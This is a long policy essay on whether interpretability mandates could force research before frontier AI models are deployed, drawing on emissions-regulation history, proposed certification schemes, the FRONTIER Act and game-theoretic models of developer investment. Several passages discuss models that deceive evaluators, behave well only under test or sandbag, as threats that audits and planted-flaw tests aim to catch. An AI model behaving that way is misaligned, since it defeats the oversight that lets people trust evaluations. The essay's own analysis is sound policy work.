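# Technology-forcing regulation and interpretability requirements for frontier AI

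## Technology-forcing standards and the gap in understanding AI models

Technology-forcing regulation sets a requirement that no available technology meets and a deadline for industry to meet it. Probably the most famous American example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set limits on car exhaust that no carmaker could then meet. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly bar a company from deploying a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time) until the company could show that it understands how the model works internally. Such a law is an interpretability mandate. Developers cannot yet meet any demanding version of this condition, so the mandate would start as a ban. It is debatable whether the ban would prompt the research needed to lift it. Governments might weaken the mandate, companies might find ways to pass without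 understanding much, or the ban might stay in force.

### Rules that lead technology and rules that follow it

Definitions differ on how far a technology-forcing standard may exceed what existing technology can do. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, gives the example of a refrigerator standard that is slightly beyond present feasibility and takes effect some years after its announcement. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds the condition that the technology, even if not ready for the market, must have been shown to work in an experiment or a pilot. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor of the 1970 Act, set no such condition and told the Senate that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time."

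A technology-following standard, by contrast, requires only what someone has already achieved. In the 1950s the legal counsel of Los Angeles County advised that the county could not lawfully require exhaust controls until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market." California took a similar approach in the early 1960s. *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009) explains that new cars would need pollution controls only after regulators had certified two devices that met the state's limit. The state required two because a single certified device would have given its inventor a monopoly. Carmakers therefore had a reason to keep quiet about their own progress. In March 1964 they told the state that they could not comply before 1967. Three months later regulators certified four devices, all from independent firms, and the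 requirement took effect for 1966. By August the carmakers had announced their own engine modifications. They used none of the four independent devices, and many of the independent developers left the field.

That arrangement was flawed because the firms best placed to find a solution benefited as long as none existed. Repeating it with AI would be awkward, since several of the companies that a mandate would bind also employ leading interpretability researchers.

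Rules can also be divided into performance standards, which specify the outcome and leave the means to the firm, and design standards, which specify exactly how to comply (Coglianese and Nash 2003, *Performance-Based Regulation*). A limit on the carbon monoxide that a car emits per mile is a performance standard, while an order to fit a particular exhaust device is a design standard. In practice the two overlap. An American court remarked in 1988, as quoted by the Mercatus Center, that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. Technology-forcing rules can take either form (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*), but a performance standard lets a firm use any technology it has or can invent. An interpretability mandate that only one research technique could satisfy would in effect be a design standard, and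 its success would depend on that technique being the right one.

A drawback of performance standards is that the regulator must be able to measure the result. Regulators can measure exhaust in grams per mile, but understanding of an AI model has no unit, so they would have to use a proxy metric. Firms can game a proxy by raising the measured score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. Even firms acting in good faith can cause harm if the rule leaves something out. Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, cite New Zealand's building code, which covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing. Builders met it with cheaper materials that let in the rain, and by one account tens of thousands of homes may have rotted.

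### Why a trained network is opaque

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so a person can trace what an application does to the instruction responsible. Engineers building a large language model choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, but they do not write the rules the model follows. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. When the model runs, it turns the input text into further lists of numbers, called activations, which the weights transform layer by layer into an output. A developer can inspect all these numbers, but nobody knows what most of them represent, or why together they produce one word rather than another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, repeats a colleague's description of such systems as "grown more than they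 are built."

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by identifying the internal representations and computations that produce it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and intervene on the network to test those predictions. The intervention distinguishes this work from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a decision afterwards that may not match how the network reached it.

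The variables that researchers usually look for are features, patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "this text is in French." Early work found some single neurons (the individual units of a network) that stood for one concept each. Most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated ones. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard simplified model. The activity *h* of a layer is a weighted sum of directions,

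*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₔ*w*ₔ,

where *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, *wᵢ* is the direction that represents it, and the number of features *d* exceeds the number of dimensions *m*. Only *m* directions can stand at right angles to one another, so some of the *d* directions must overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up traces of others.

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Suppose "in French" pushes a number up and "mentions a dog" pushes the same number down. If each feature is rare, few texts have both, so a positive number nearly always means French and a negative one a dog. A decoder that cuts off at zero can then recover both features almost perfectly, while a purely linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each. Superposition thus lets the network represent more concepts but makes the network much harder for an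 outsider to read.

Researchers separate the features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list it learns without labels. According to Amodei, Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating. He guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet cover at most about 3 per cent of its concepts.

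A probe is simpler. The researcher chooses a property in advance and trains a small classifier to detect it from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it.

Features also act on one another, and a group of features that together carry out a computation is called a circuit. Amodei reports that when a user asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin." Researchers can test such an explanation by changing the features involved. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. At the time of Amodei's essay, the company had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

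### What a law could mean by understanding

Such results support claims of very different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, from showing that a feature is present in the network to explaining how the network computes. A claim near the top requires intervening on the network and measuring how its behaviour changes. A legislator faces a similar choice, because "understanding a model" could mean at least three things.

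The most ambitious standard would require a complete account of the features and circuits that matter in a network and how they produce the model's behaviour in all circumstances. No one is close to producing one, as it would have to cover perhaps a billion concepts. It is also unclear who could read such an account, since Anthropic already relies on AI models to label the features it finds.

A law might instead require reliable detection of named dangerous properties, such as a disposition to deceive users or to seek power. Amodei describes the long-run goal as a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of such problems without explaining everything else about the model. Outward behaviour is weak evidence of these properties, because a model disposed to deceive could also behave well under test. Even without deception, test results can depend on how a request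 is worded. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 160 harmful requests, each reworded in 20 ways that kept the meaning. The safety score varied with the wording by at least 5 per cent for most of the models, and by as much as 20 per cent for one, Mixtral 8x7B. These models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in frontier systems, but tests of those systems also sample only a few of an enormous number of possible inputs.

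Methods for detecting flaws can at least be tested. In a planted-flaw audit, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it, so the right answer is known. Anthropic has run such an exercise, and several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Finding an existing flaw is still easier than proving that a model has none, and legislators would have to specify which of the two a statute requires.

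Finally, a law might require explanations of individual decisions. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law already requires decisions to be explainable and so rules out opaque models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes a radiologist who needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features. Such explanations matter to the people affected, but they serve a different purpose from detecting dangerous behaviour. A developer could faithfully explain ten thousand loan decisions and still miss a dangerous behaviour that none of those applications triggered, and a scan that found no deception would not tell an applicant why the bank refused the loan.

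Detection seems the most sensible target for the dangers that motivate a mandate on frontier models. It also comes closest to the National Research Council's idea of technology forcing, because planted-flaw audits are something like a pilot demonstration, though only for faults that people chose to plant. A mandate to give a complete account of a model would have no such pilot, and would require Muskie's willingness to demand what seems impossible.

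### A ban that might pay for its own end

A mandate that no developer can satisfy is in effect an indefinite pause, because it forbids the deployment of every model it covers and sets no end date. Stanovsky and colleagues raise a related objection to existing plans to assess AI models before release, which they think cannot work without major breakthroughs in interpretability. A car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres per hour should withstand a slower one, because engineers have a physical theory of crashes, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The researchers propose that regulators stop trying to certify models in advance and instead require human oversight of high-risk applications.

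Amodei also opposes a mandate for now because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do." He runs a company that the law would bind, so his view calls for some caution. But he also wants far more interpretability research, and his objection is fair until someone specifies the test.

In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), a case about power-plant emissions, a unanimous Supreme Court held that a state could choose to force technology "or lose a certain industry if attainment is not possible." The opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) also lists forms of relief. A state could grant a variance to a plant that could not comply. The federal regulator could extend the main deadline by two years, or postpone a compliance date by one year if compliance was infeasible and the plant's continued operation was essential to national security or to public health or welfare. A provision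 that lets a regulator postpone a standard on stated conditions is called a suspension clause. With such clauses available, the regulator may postpone the standard, and an industry that misses its deadline may well stay open. Dilution means weakening a standard after adoption by delaying its date or widening its exemptions.

Defenders of technology forcing reply that the ban gives developers a financial reason to fund the research needed to lift it. Without a mandate, a developer can sell its model whether or not anyone understands it, so spending another million dollars on interpretability brings in little revenue. A mandate stops the developer from selling a new model until that model passes. If the withheld model would earn, say, $500 million a month after costs, a method that brings approval forward by one month is worth up to that much to the developer, which should be willing to spend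 accordingly on researchers and computing power. John Gardner, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, made a similar argument from experience in 1967, saying that pollution control had tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand."

A legal standard might give interpretability research the "forcing function" that Orgad and colleagues complain it lacks. Benchmarks provide one in the rest of machine learning, where a new method must beat the old ones on an agreed test. But interpretability has no agreed measures of success, so lawmakers have no ready-made test to write into a statute.

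The reply also assumes that the research is held back by a lack of money. If the bottleneck is ideas, a larger budget would help less. Amodei said that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years at the pace of progress at the time. A mandate that cut that wait to two or three years would have considerable merit, but one that left it unchanged would keep new frontier models off the market for most of a decade, if governments held firm that long. A ban on deployment also might not stop a developer from using its newest model internally, which would reduce the financial pressure and leave some of the danger in place.

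Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether a hard standard speeds up research beyond what firms would have done anyway. The second is whether the standard remains in force after its deadline, with its level unchanged and its test still measuring what it was meant to measure. The answers depend on each other. A company that expects a suspension will spend its money lobbying for one, and a government that reaches the deadline with no working method in sight will find a suspension hard to refuse.

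## Proposals to require understanding before deployment, and the alternatives

In 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, advised a US Senate subcommittee on how to regulate AI. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he proposed applying a principle from the rules for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, that a provider must show a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. He wrote, "If that's not possible, so be it." Muskie had taken a similar position with industry in 1970.

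Russell's criteria, however, concern what a system does rather than how it works. Providers would have to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, gave guidance on biological or chemical weapons, or defamed a real person. In 2023, a regulator that strictly enforced the defamation rule alone would probably have had to take the leading chatbots off the market. ChatGPT had recently made false accusations against an American law professor and an Australian mayor, and training on human feedback had made unacceptable answers rarer without eliminating them.

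Russell expected such behavioural rules to push developers into research on making AI predictable and controllable. That seems plausible, but developers would have an incentive to comply in the cheapest way. A developer could reduce defamation by having a second program block any answer that accuses a named person of a crime, without learning why the model makes false accusations. Developers would fund interpretability research only if it were cheaper or more reliable than such filters.

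Russell relied on behaviour even though he also told the senators that nobody knows what goals a large language model has acquired. He thought nobody could write the stronger rule, because regulators could not define a criterion that would catch only the systems that threaten human survival, and engineers had no accepted template for a safe design like the one they have for nuclear power stations. He called his requirements necessary but not sufficient, and wanted governments to mandate provably safe AI once someone had developed it. So even Russell proposed a technology-following standard for a model's internal workings. He also said, citing hundreds of papers on the inside of language models, that the remaining ignorance "is not for want of trying," which counts a little against the idea that more money would soon end it.

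### Asking for internal evidence

A law could instead require internal evidence directly. Informal proposals would do this by requiring a certificate before anyone can offer a high-risk model to the public. In Britain, for instance, a short Act of Parliament could create the requirement and leave the details to secondary legislation, which ministers can revise more easily as methods improve. The requirement would apply to models above a risk threshold, especially those that can start tasks on their own, modify themselves or pursue plans over long periods.

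To earn the certificate, a developer would have to identify the parts of the network behind those abilities and show that it can control them, by altering a part and producing the change in behaviour it predicted. Assessors would also check for deception. They could vary the signs that the model is being watched to see whether its behaviour changes, and look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The model would have to behave acceptably in unfamiliar conditions too. If the evidence were incomplete, unreliable or easy to game, the assessors would refuse the certificate, and the developer could offer a weaker model or block British users. If it did neither, regulators could order app stores, payment companies and, as a last resort, internet providers to cut it off.

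Only the first of those requirements, control over parts of the network, needs interpretability. Anthropic controlled a single feature in its Golden Gate Bridge experiment, but a certificate would need to cover every feature that matters to the risk, and nobody has a list of those. An assessor who took the word "incomplete" literally would refuse every application. A more lenient assessor would have to accept partial coverage, such as 80 per cent of the known risky features, without knowing how many risky features were still unknown.

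The scheme could guard against gaming by keeping the test items secret, replacing them regularly, and having several independent teams attack the model. Assessors could examine the weights inside a secure facility that prevented them from taking a copy. Secret items stop a developer from training its model to pass them, but they also make it harder for the developer to tell which research would help it earn the certificate. A company will hesitate to spend $100 million on a method that may not help it pass. The scheme would need to publish what the test covers while withholding the items themselves, as school examinations do with a syllabus and an exam paper.

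A developer's incentive to obtain the certificate would depend on the size of the market it gave access to. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year after costs, including $800 million (4 per cent) from Britain, and the research needed for the certificate would cost $1 billion a year. The developer would make more money by leaving Britain. If the European Union provided another 20 per cent of earnings and recognised the same certificate, $4.8 billion would be at stake and the research would be worth paying for. A medium-sized country acting alone might therefore deprive its residents of the newest models without changing how anyone builds them. It would also remain exposed to some of the danger, since a cyberattack or epidemic that began with a model used elsewhere could still reach it.

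A milder law would require developers to explain their systems' decisions, perhaps as an alternative to a pause in AI development. Testers can help explain a decision without relying on the system's own account by changing one factor at a time, such as the income on a loan application, and recording whether the answer changes. This works less well for testing whether a model plans to seize power, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both answer no. Testers would have to find the model's internal estimate of its chances of success, raise it, and see what the model then did. A developer might claim to have found that estimate when it had not.

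Even an imperfect duty to explain could have some value, though the case for it is modest at best. It would burden developers most when their systems' concepts are least like human ones, and so might steer them towards systems that people have a better chance of understanding. But it would be difficult to draft. A broad definition of AI would burden much useful and harmless software, a narrow one would leave loopholes, and companies and regulators would argue constantly over whether an explanation was adequate. A legislature might not pass a strict version until after a serious accident.

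### The case for waiting

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, sent to the US telecommunications agency NTIA in 2023, recommended that governments fund interpretability research but not yet require models to be interpretable. Anthropic argued that developers could not meet such a requirement, that nobody knew when they would be able to, and that nobody knew how to measure interpretability. It also warned governments about "explanations" that offer no real insight into a model.

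The inability to comply is a weak objection, because every technology-forcing rule requires something companies cannot yet do. Anthropic partly conceded the point. It thought an explainability requirement might be reasonable in future for models above some level of capability, and that such a requirement "could incentivize labs to invest more in interpretability research."

Uncertainty about timing is more serious, since a legislature that cannot estimate when a method will arrive may set a deadline much too early or too late. But this is mainly an argument about the deadline, and a suspension clause could reduce the harm from a bad guess, though it might encourage developers to wait for the suspension.

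The strongest objection is that there is no test for whether developers understand their models. Amodei's later complaint about what a law should require is essentially the same. A law that only requires developers to understand their models gives their research no direction. Technology-forcing rules are meant for technology that does not yet exist, but that does not answer the objection that regulators also lack a test for compliance.

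A narrower test could address part of this complaint. Suppose a government laboratory makes 20 copies of a model and plants a hidden flaw in ten of them. The developer passes if its method flags at least nine of the flawed copies and no more than one of the sound ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each copy would pass about once in 8,700 attempts. This rule is nearly as definite as a limit on carbon monoxide, and it doesn't require agreement on what understanding is. It would not guarantee safety, because flaws that arise on their own in training may be unlike the planted ones, and a developer could tune its detector to the laboratory's way of planting them. A law could therefore include a definite requirement, but nobody can yet write a test whose passing would show that a model is safe.

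Requiring developers to detect planted flaws would also let them use whatever methods worked, including ones that don't involve examining the model's internals. This would fit the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to secure outcomes and leave the methods largely to developers. A clause that prescribed interpretability would be a design standard, resting on techniques that may not yet be good enough. The freedom to choose methods is an advantage if the aim is to find flaws, but the rule might lead to less investment in interpretability than its supporters hope.

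Anthropic supported some other strict rules in the same comment. It recommended halting the deployment of any model that exceeded a risk threshold without adequate safeguards, and requiring outsiders to attack every advanced model before its release. But it wanted governments to build up those outside teams first, because nearly all the people with the necessary skills worked for AI companies. In each case, Anthropic wanted a working test to exist before the law required developers to pass it. This order is sensible if someone will build the test without a legal requirement, but otherwise the requirement would never take effect.

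A mandate would delay Anthropic's releases, but it could also benefit the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations, and a company ahead in the field might profit from a standard its rivals could not meet. This potential benefit makes Anthropic's opposition to a mandate somewhat more credible. It also means that lawmakers should be wary if Anthropic ever asks for one, much as California was wary of giving the inventor of a single exhaust device a monopoly.

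### Disclosure, grants, prizes and purchasing

Governments could also try to encourage investment in interpretability without keeping any model off the market. The lightest option is disclosure. Amodei would require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from one another and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. Such a rule would cost little and wouldn't require an agreed measure of understanding. But a company that did no interpretability work could comply by saying so, with only some damage to its reputation.

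Grants do not need an agreed measure either, since reviewers can judge whether a project looks promising. Anthropic favoured grants to universities, nonprofits and companies, partly because researchers outside the leading laboratories can do useful work on smaller models. A policy memorandum from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, adds prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, provided someone makes it to an agreed specification.

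Prizes and advance commitments raise the measurement problem again, because the government must determine who has won. Milestone payments would ease it by splitting the goal into smaller steps. A government might pay first for a method that finds planted flaws in a small model, then for one that works on a larger model, and finally for one that withstands a rival team's attempts to defeat it. Each step would still need a clear test, but a flaw in an early test would waste only part of the money.

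For a large developer, a prize is a much weaker incentive than a mandate. A developer that loses $500 million a month while its model waits for approval would lose as much in six days as it could win from a $100 million prize, although that prize could matter a great deal to a university group or a startup. Mistakes in designing a prize also do less harm. A mandate that nobody can meet keeps useful products from the public, whereas the government simply keeps its money if nobody wins a prize. If the test is poor, a prize rewards the wrong method, but a mandate officially certifies models that may be dangerous. A prize would therefore be a good way to try out a test before writing it into a statute.

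Government purchasing requires a less precise measure of interpretability than a prize or a mandate does, because a buyer can prefer the more interpretable of two systems without deciding whether either is interpretable enough. The Federation of American Scientists memorandum suggests that federal agencies treat ignorance of a system's inner workings as a cost when they compare bids. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $12 million. If the agency adds $3 million to the first price for the risk of unexplained failures, the interpretable system wins. But the agency needs a way to rank the systems and justify the $3 million. The memorandum concedes that ranking companies' interpretability efforts is "currently challenging" and that disclosure may not provide enough information to do it. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology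 (NIST) could develop measures, although this might be premature.

Outside researchers lack access as well as money. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complain that most American companies give outsiders no access to the internal activity of their models. OpenAI had invented models trained to reason in long chains of text and had the better ones, but outsiders could not study their internals, so research at the time concentrated on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The researchers propose a system that lets outsiders run their analysis code alongside a model on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights. They also ask for sustained funding, computing power set aside for interpretability, and a working group at NIST to write standards for access. They have an interest in this, since Bau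 directs the project that built the system and McGrath co-founded an interpretability company. Still, lack of access seems to be a real bottleneck. A mandate would not necessarily remove it, because a developer would have good reason to pay its own researchers but little reason to let outsiders in.

Amodei also proposes using export controls on advanced chips to gain time. If democracies led China by a year or two, he argues, they could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Export controls would not by themselves fund interpretability research, and a company could just as easily use the extra time to make its models more capable.

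### Power to block releases

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In an essay covered by Axios in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he called for mandatory testing and wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of frontier models that "do not meet high standards of safety." Axios wrote that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time and were sure to bring accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

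The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to the full report and to their most capable models. As one option for enforcement, a government agency could prohibit a developer from deploying further models if it had skipped the required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

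None of these obligations on developers requires interpretability evidence. Anthropic also places the burden of proof differently from Russell. Under his principle, a model stays off the market until the provider shows that it is safe, whereas under this option it can stay on the market unless someone has broken a procedural rule or found a significant danger. If an evaluator with unlimited time and access has no way to tell whether a model is deceptive, and finds no significant risk, the agency has no ground to act. A release can be blocked because evaluators had too little access to the model, but not because they lacked a working method. An interpretability mandate would differ mainly in treating the lack of such a method as a reason to keep the model off the market.

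A related bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill. This requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would report at least twice a year on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The developer would have to provide the verifier with the systems, records and staff it reasonably needed.

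An earlier draft called for similar audits. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* traces the idea to an Illinois bill that had just passed the legislature and also required independent audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some industry pushback against the auditing and data-sharing rules. The sponsors kept the verifiers and introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

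The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no corrective action was available. This is close to Russell's "so be it," except that the government would have to establish the danger first. The Secretary could also suspend a model's development and the developer's own use of it, which a ban on deployment alone would not cover.

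The bill's rules for developers' safety plans and for verifiers do not require evidence about a model's internal workings. Each would-be verifier proposes its own benchmarks, technologies and methods, and the Department decides whether they are adequate. Fathom, an organisation that advocates this model of oversight, praises the bill for not fixing one testing method in law. The Department could also revoke a verifier's licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. The bill does not mention interpretability, but once one verifier had developed an interpretability test that reliably caught deceptive models, the Department could in effect require the others to match it.

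It is less clear who would pay for that work. A verifier with a stricter test might lose clients to more lenient competitors until the Department stepped in. Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random. A developer that funded the work would be paying for a harder examination of its own models, which it could keep selling without paying.

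## Economic theory: when a hard standard induces research and when it induces delay

A developer would decide how much to spend on research to satisfy an interpretability mandate based on how much profit it would lose by failing, how likely the regulator is to enforce the rule, and how much the research would improve its chance of passing. Economists have studied similar decisions since the 1980s, mostly in pollution control.

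### The developer's calculation

Let *V* be the profit a developer loses if the regulator blocks its model, and let *q* be the probability that the regulator enforces the rule against a developer that is not ready at the deadline. Let *p*(*I*) be the probability that the developer is ready after spending *I* on research. The developer then expects the mandate to cost it

*I* + *q*·*V*·(1 − *p*(*I*)),

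which is the research budget plus the profit at risk, weighted by the chance that the developer fails and the regulator acts. An extra dollar of research adds a dollar to the first term and takes *p*′(*I*)·*q*·*V* off the second, where *p*′(*I*) is the rise in the chance of being ready per extra dollar. The developer should therefore keep spending as long as

*p*′(*I*)·*q*·*V* > 1.

With the same science and the same market, a developer may or may not invest in research depending on *q*, how likely it thinks the government is to follow through. Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is $10 billion and that $300 million of research raises the chance of being ready by ten percentage points. If *q* is 0.9, the research is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $10 billion, or $900 million, and the developer invests. If *q* is 0.1, the same research is worth only $100 million and the developer does not invest. The developer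 breaks even when *q* is 0.3.

Even a credible threat does not make a developer spend everything it has at stake. If the next $300 million added only four points, it would still be worth $360 million at a *q* of 0.9. If the $300 million after that added two points, it would be worth $180 million, and the developer would stop at a budget of $600 million. (This ignores any commercial value the research has of its own, which would raise the budget somewhat.)

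Raising *V*, for example by ordering developers to withdraw their existing models as well, may not make up for a weak threat. A larger loss for developers usually means a larger loss for their customers, which makes it harder for the government to carry out the threat. A milder rule could therefore give developers a stronger incentive to invest. Suppose that exempting existing models cuts *V* from $10 billion to $6 billion but raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.6, because the public would lose much less. Ten points of readiness would then be worth $360 million instead of $100 million, and the developer would invest.

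### A game between two developers

The probability of enforcement also depends on whether rivals meet the standard. If every developer fails, enforcement would keep all new frontier models off the market, so the regulator is likely to yield. If one developer passes, the others can no longer claim that the standard is impossible to meet, and customers can buy from the developer that passed.

Suppose two developers each have $10 billion at stake, and either could guarantee that it passes by spending $2 billion. The regulator enforces with probability 0.1 if neither is ready, and with probability 0.9 against an unready developer whose rival is ready. These numbers are also invented. The expected costs are as follows.

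| | B waits | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: $1 billion; B: $1 billion | A: $9 billion; B: $2 billion |
| **A invests** | A: $2 billion; B: $9 billion | A: $2 billion; B: $2 billion |

The game has two stable outcomes, both developers waiting or both investing, in which neither would gain by changing course alone. If the other developer waits, investing costs $2 billion and avoids an expected loss of only $1 billion. If the other invests, waiting saves $2 billion but brings an expected loss of $9 billion. The same law can therefore produce joint delay or a race, depending on what each developer expects the other to do. Both would prefer joint delay, so they have a reason to persuade each other and the regulator that nobody is close to a solution.

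The table leaves out the customers that A would win if the regulator blocked B. If A expects to gain more than about $1.1 billion from them, or 11 per cent of B's lost profit, it does better to invest alone, and the firms would no longer both delay. Frontier models are fairly close substitutes, so that threshold seems low, and on these numbers a mandate would probably start a research race.

However, competition makes developers invest only if they think that someone is likely to succeed. The earlier figures depend on $2 billion being certain to buy a solution. If it bought only a 20 per cent chance, A, investing alone, would have to capture all $10 billion of B's lost profit to break even. A race in which both invest would not be stable either. If B invested, the probability of enforcement against an unready A would be only 0.26, because B would probably fail too. A 20 per cent chance of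 escaping that threat is worth about $520 million to A, and even gaining all of B's customers would not quite raise the return to $2 billion.

### Regulators that cannot keep their word

Carmakers' behaviour under the Clean Air Act prompted some of the early theory. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled an industry that chooses its research jointly and a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry can invent. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises Yao as finding that the industry has an incentive to invest too little. Slow progress helps the industry because the regulator cannot easily tell whether the problem is hard or the industry is not trying hard enough.

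AI regulators are probably in a similar position. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argue that governments' limited technical and financial resources push them towards letting industry regulate itself. A regulator that must ask developers what is feasible will find it hard to reject their answer. Yao's assumption that the industry acts as one suits AI less well because it rules out a race between developers.

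*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) describes a related problem. Many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that reduce the cost of compliance. A firm may force the regulator to abandon the rule by refusing to invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem, by analogy with a supplier that builds a factory for a single customer and then has to accept whatever price the customer offers. Here the regulator is in the supplier's position, because its rule is worth enforcing only if firms have invested.

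Kleit (1992), in *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation*, explains why firms' refusal to invest can work. If they have not made the investment by the deadline, enforcement may do society significant harm, and the firms know this. The policy is time-inconsistent, meaning the government has good reason to announce it but no longer has good reason to enforce it at the deadline. Even a regulator that is neither corrupt nor weak might give way because it cares only about the public interest.

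Gersbach and Glazer found that an emissions tax may not solve the hold-up problem, because the government can set a lenient tax once it sees that nobody has invested. Tradeable permits can solve it, because they allow an outcome in which all firms invest and the government has no reason to go back on the rule, even if the permits are cheap and nobody trades them. Permits are presumably attractive in part because a firm that has not invested can buy them from one that has, so the government does not have to shut that firm down.

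Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, describe a similar scheme with taxes and subsidies. Two firms make the same product, and each can eliminate its emissions by paying a fixed sum. The government cannot punish a firm directly for failing to invest, because a court cannot verify the investment. Research is their clearest example, since a firm can always claim that it tried and did not get the full benefit. The government therefore taxes emissions instead. If both firms pollute, they pay an ordinary tax. If only one pollutes, its tax goes to its clean rival as a subsidy. If neither pollutes, no money changes hands. The scheme gives each firm an additional reason to invest, because investing ensures that it won't have to subsidise its competitor.

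Whether the scheme works depends on how the firms compete. If they compete on quantity and damage is proportional to emissions, the government can always get both firms to invest by announcing the subsidy rate. If they compete on price, announcing the subsidy does not work, and announcing the tax gets only one firm to invest.

An AI version might charge a developer $1 billion for deploying a model that failed an interpretability test and give the money to a rival whose model passed. A developer would therefore be $2 billion better off if it passed and its rival failed than if the reverse happened. This threat would be more believable than a mandate because the government would not have to ban anything. However, the failed model would stay on sale, so the scheme would appeal to someone who mainly wants more research and much less to someone who thinks the models are too dangerous to deploy.

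### Rivalry as a substitute for commitment

Puller's own model allows the firms to act separately. The regulator announces a standard, the firms do research to make compliance cheaper, the regulator revises the standard in the light of their results, and the firms then compete for customers. Everyone is fully informed and research always succeeds. A firm's innovation has two strategic effects in this model. It encourages the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises the firm's own costs (the ratchet effect). The tighter standard also raises the costs of its rivals, who may be worse prepared. A firm innovates up to the point where

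lower compliance costs + harm to rivals = ratchet effect + help to rivals from leaked technology + cost of research,

with each term measured for a little extra innovation.

Puller then used a numerical example to compare a regulator that commits to its first standard with one that can revise it. In the table, the standard is the share of pollution damage per unit of output that firms must eliminate. The last column gives the gain in social welfare as a share of the largest gain that a planner could achieve by controlling both the standard and the research.

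| Market | Regulator | Standard | Innovation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Committed | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | Free to revise | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms | Committed | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
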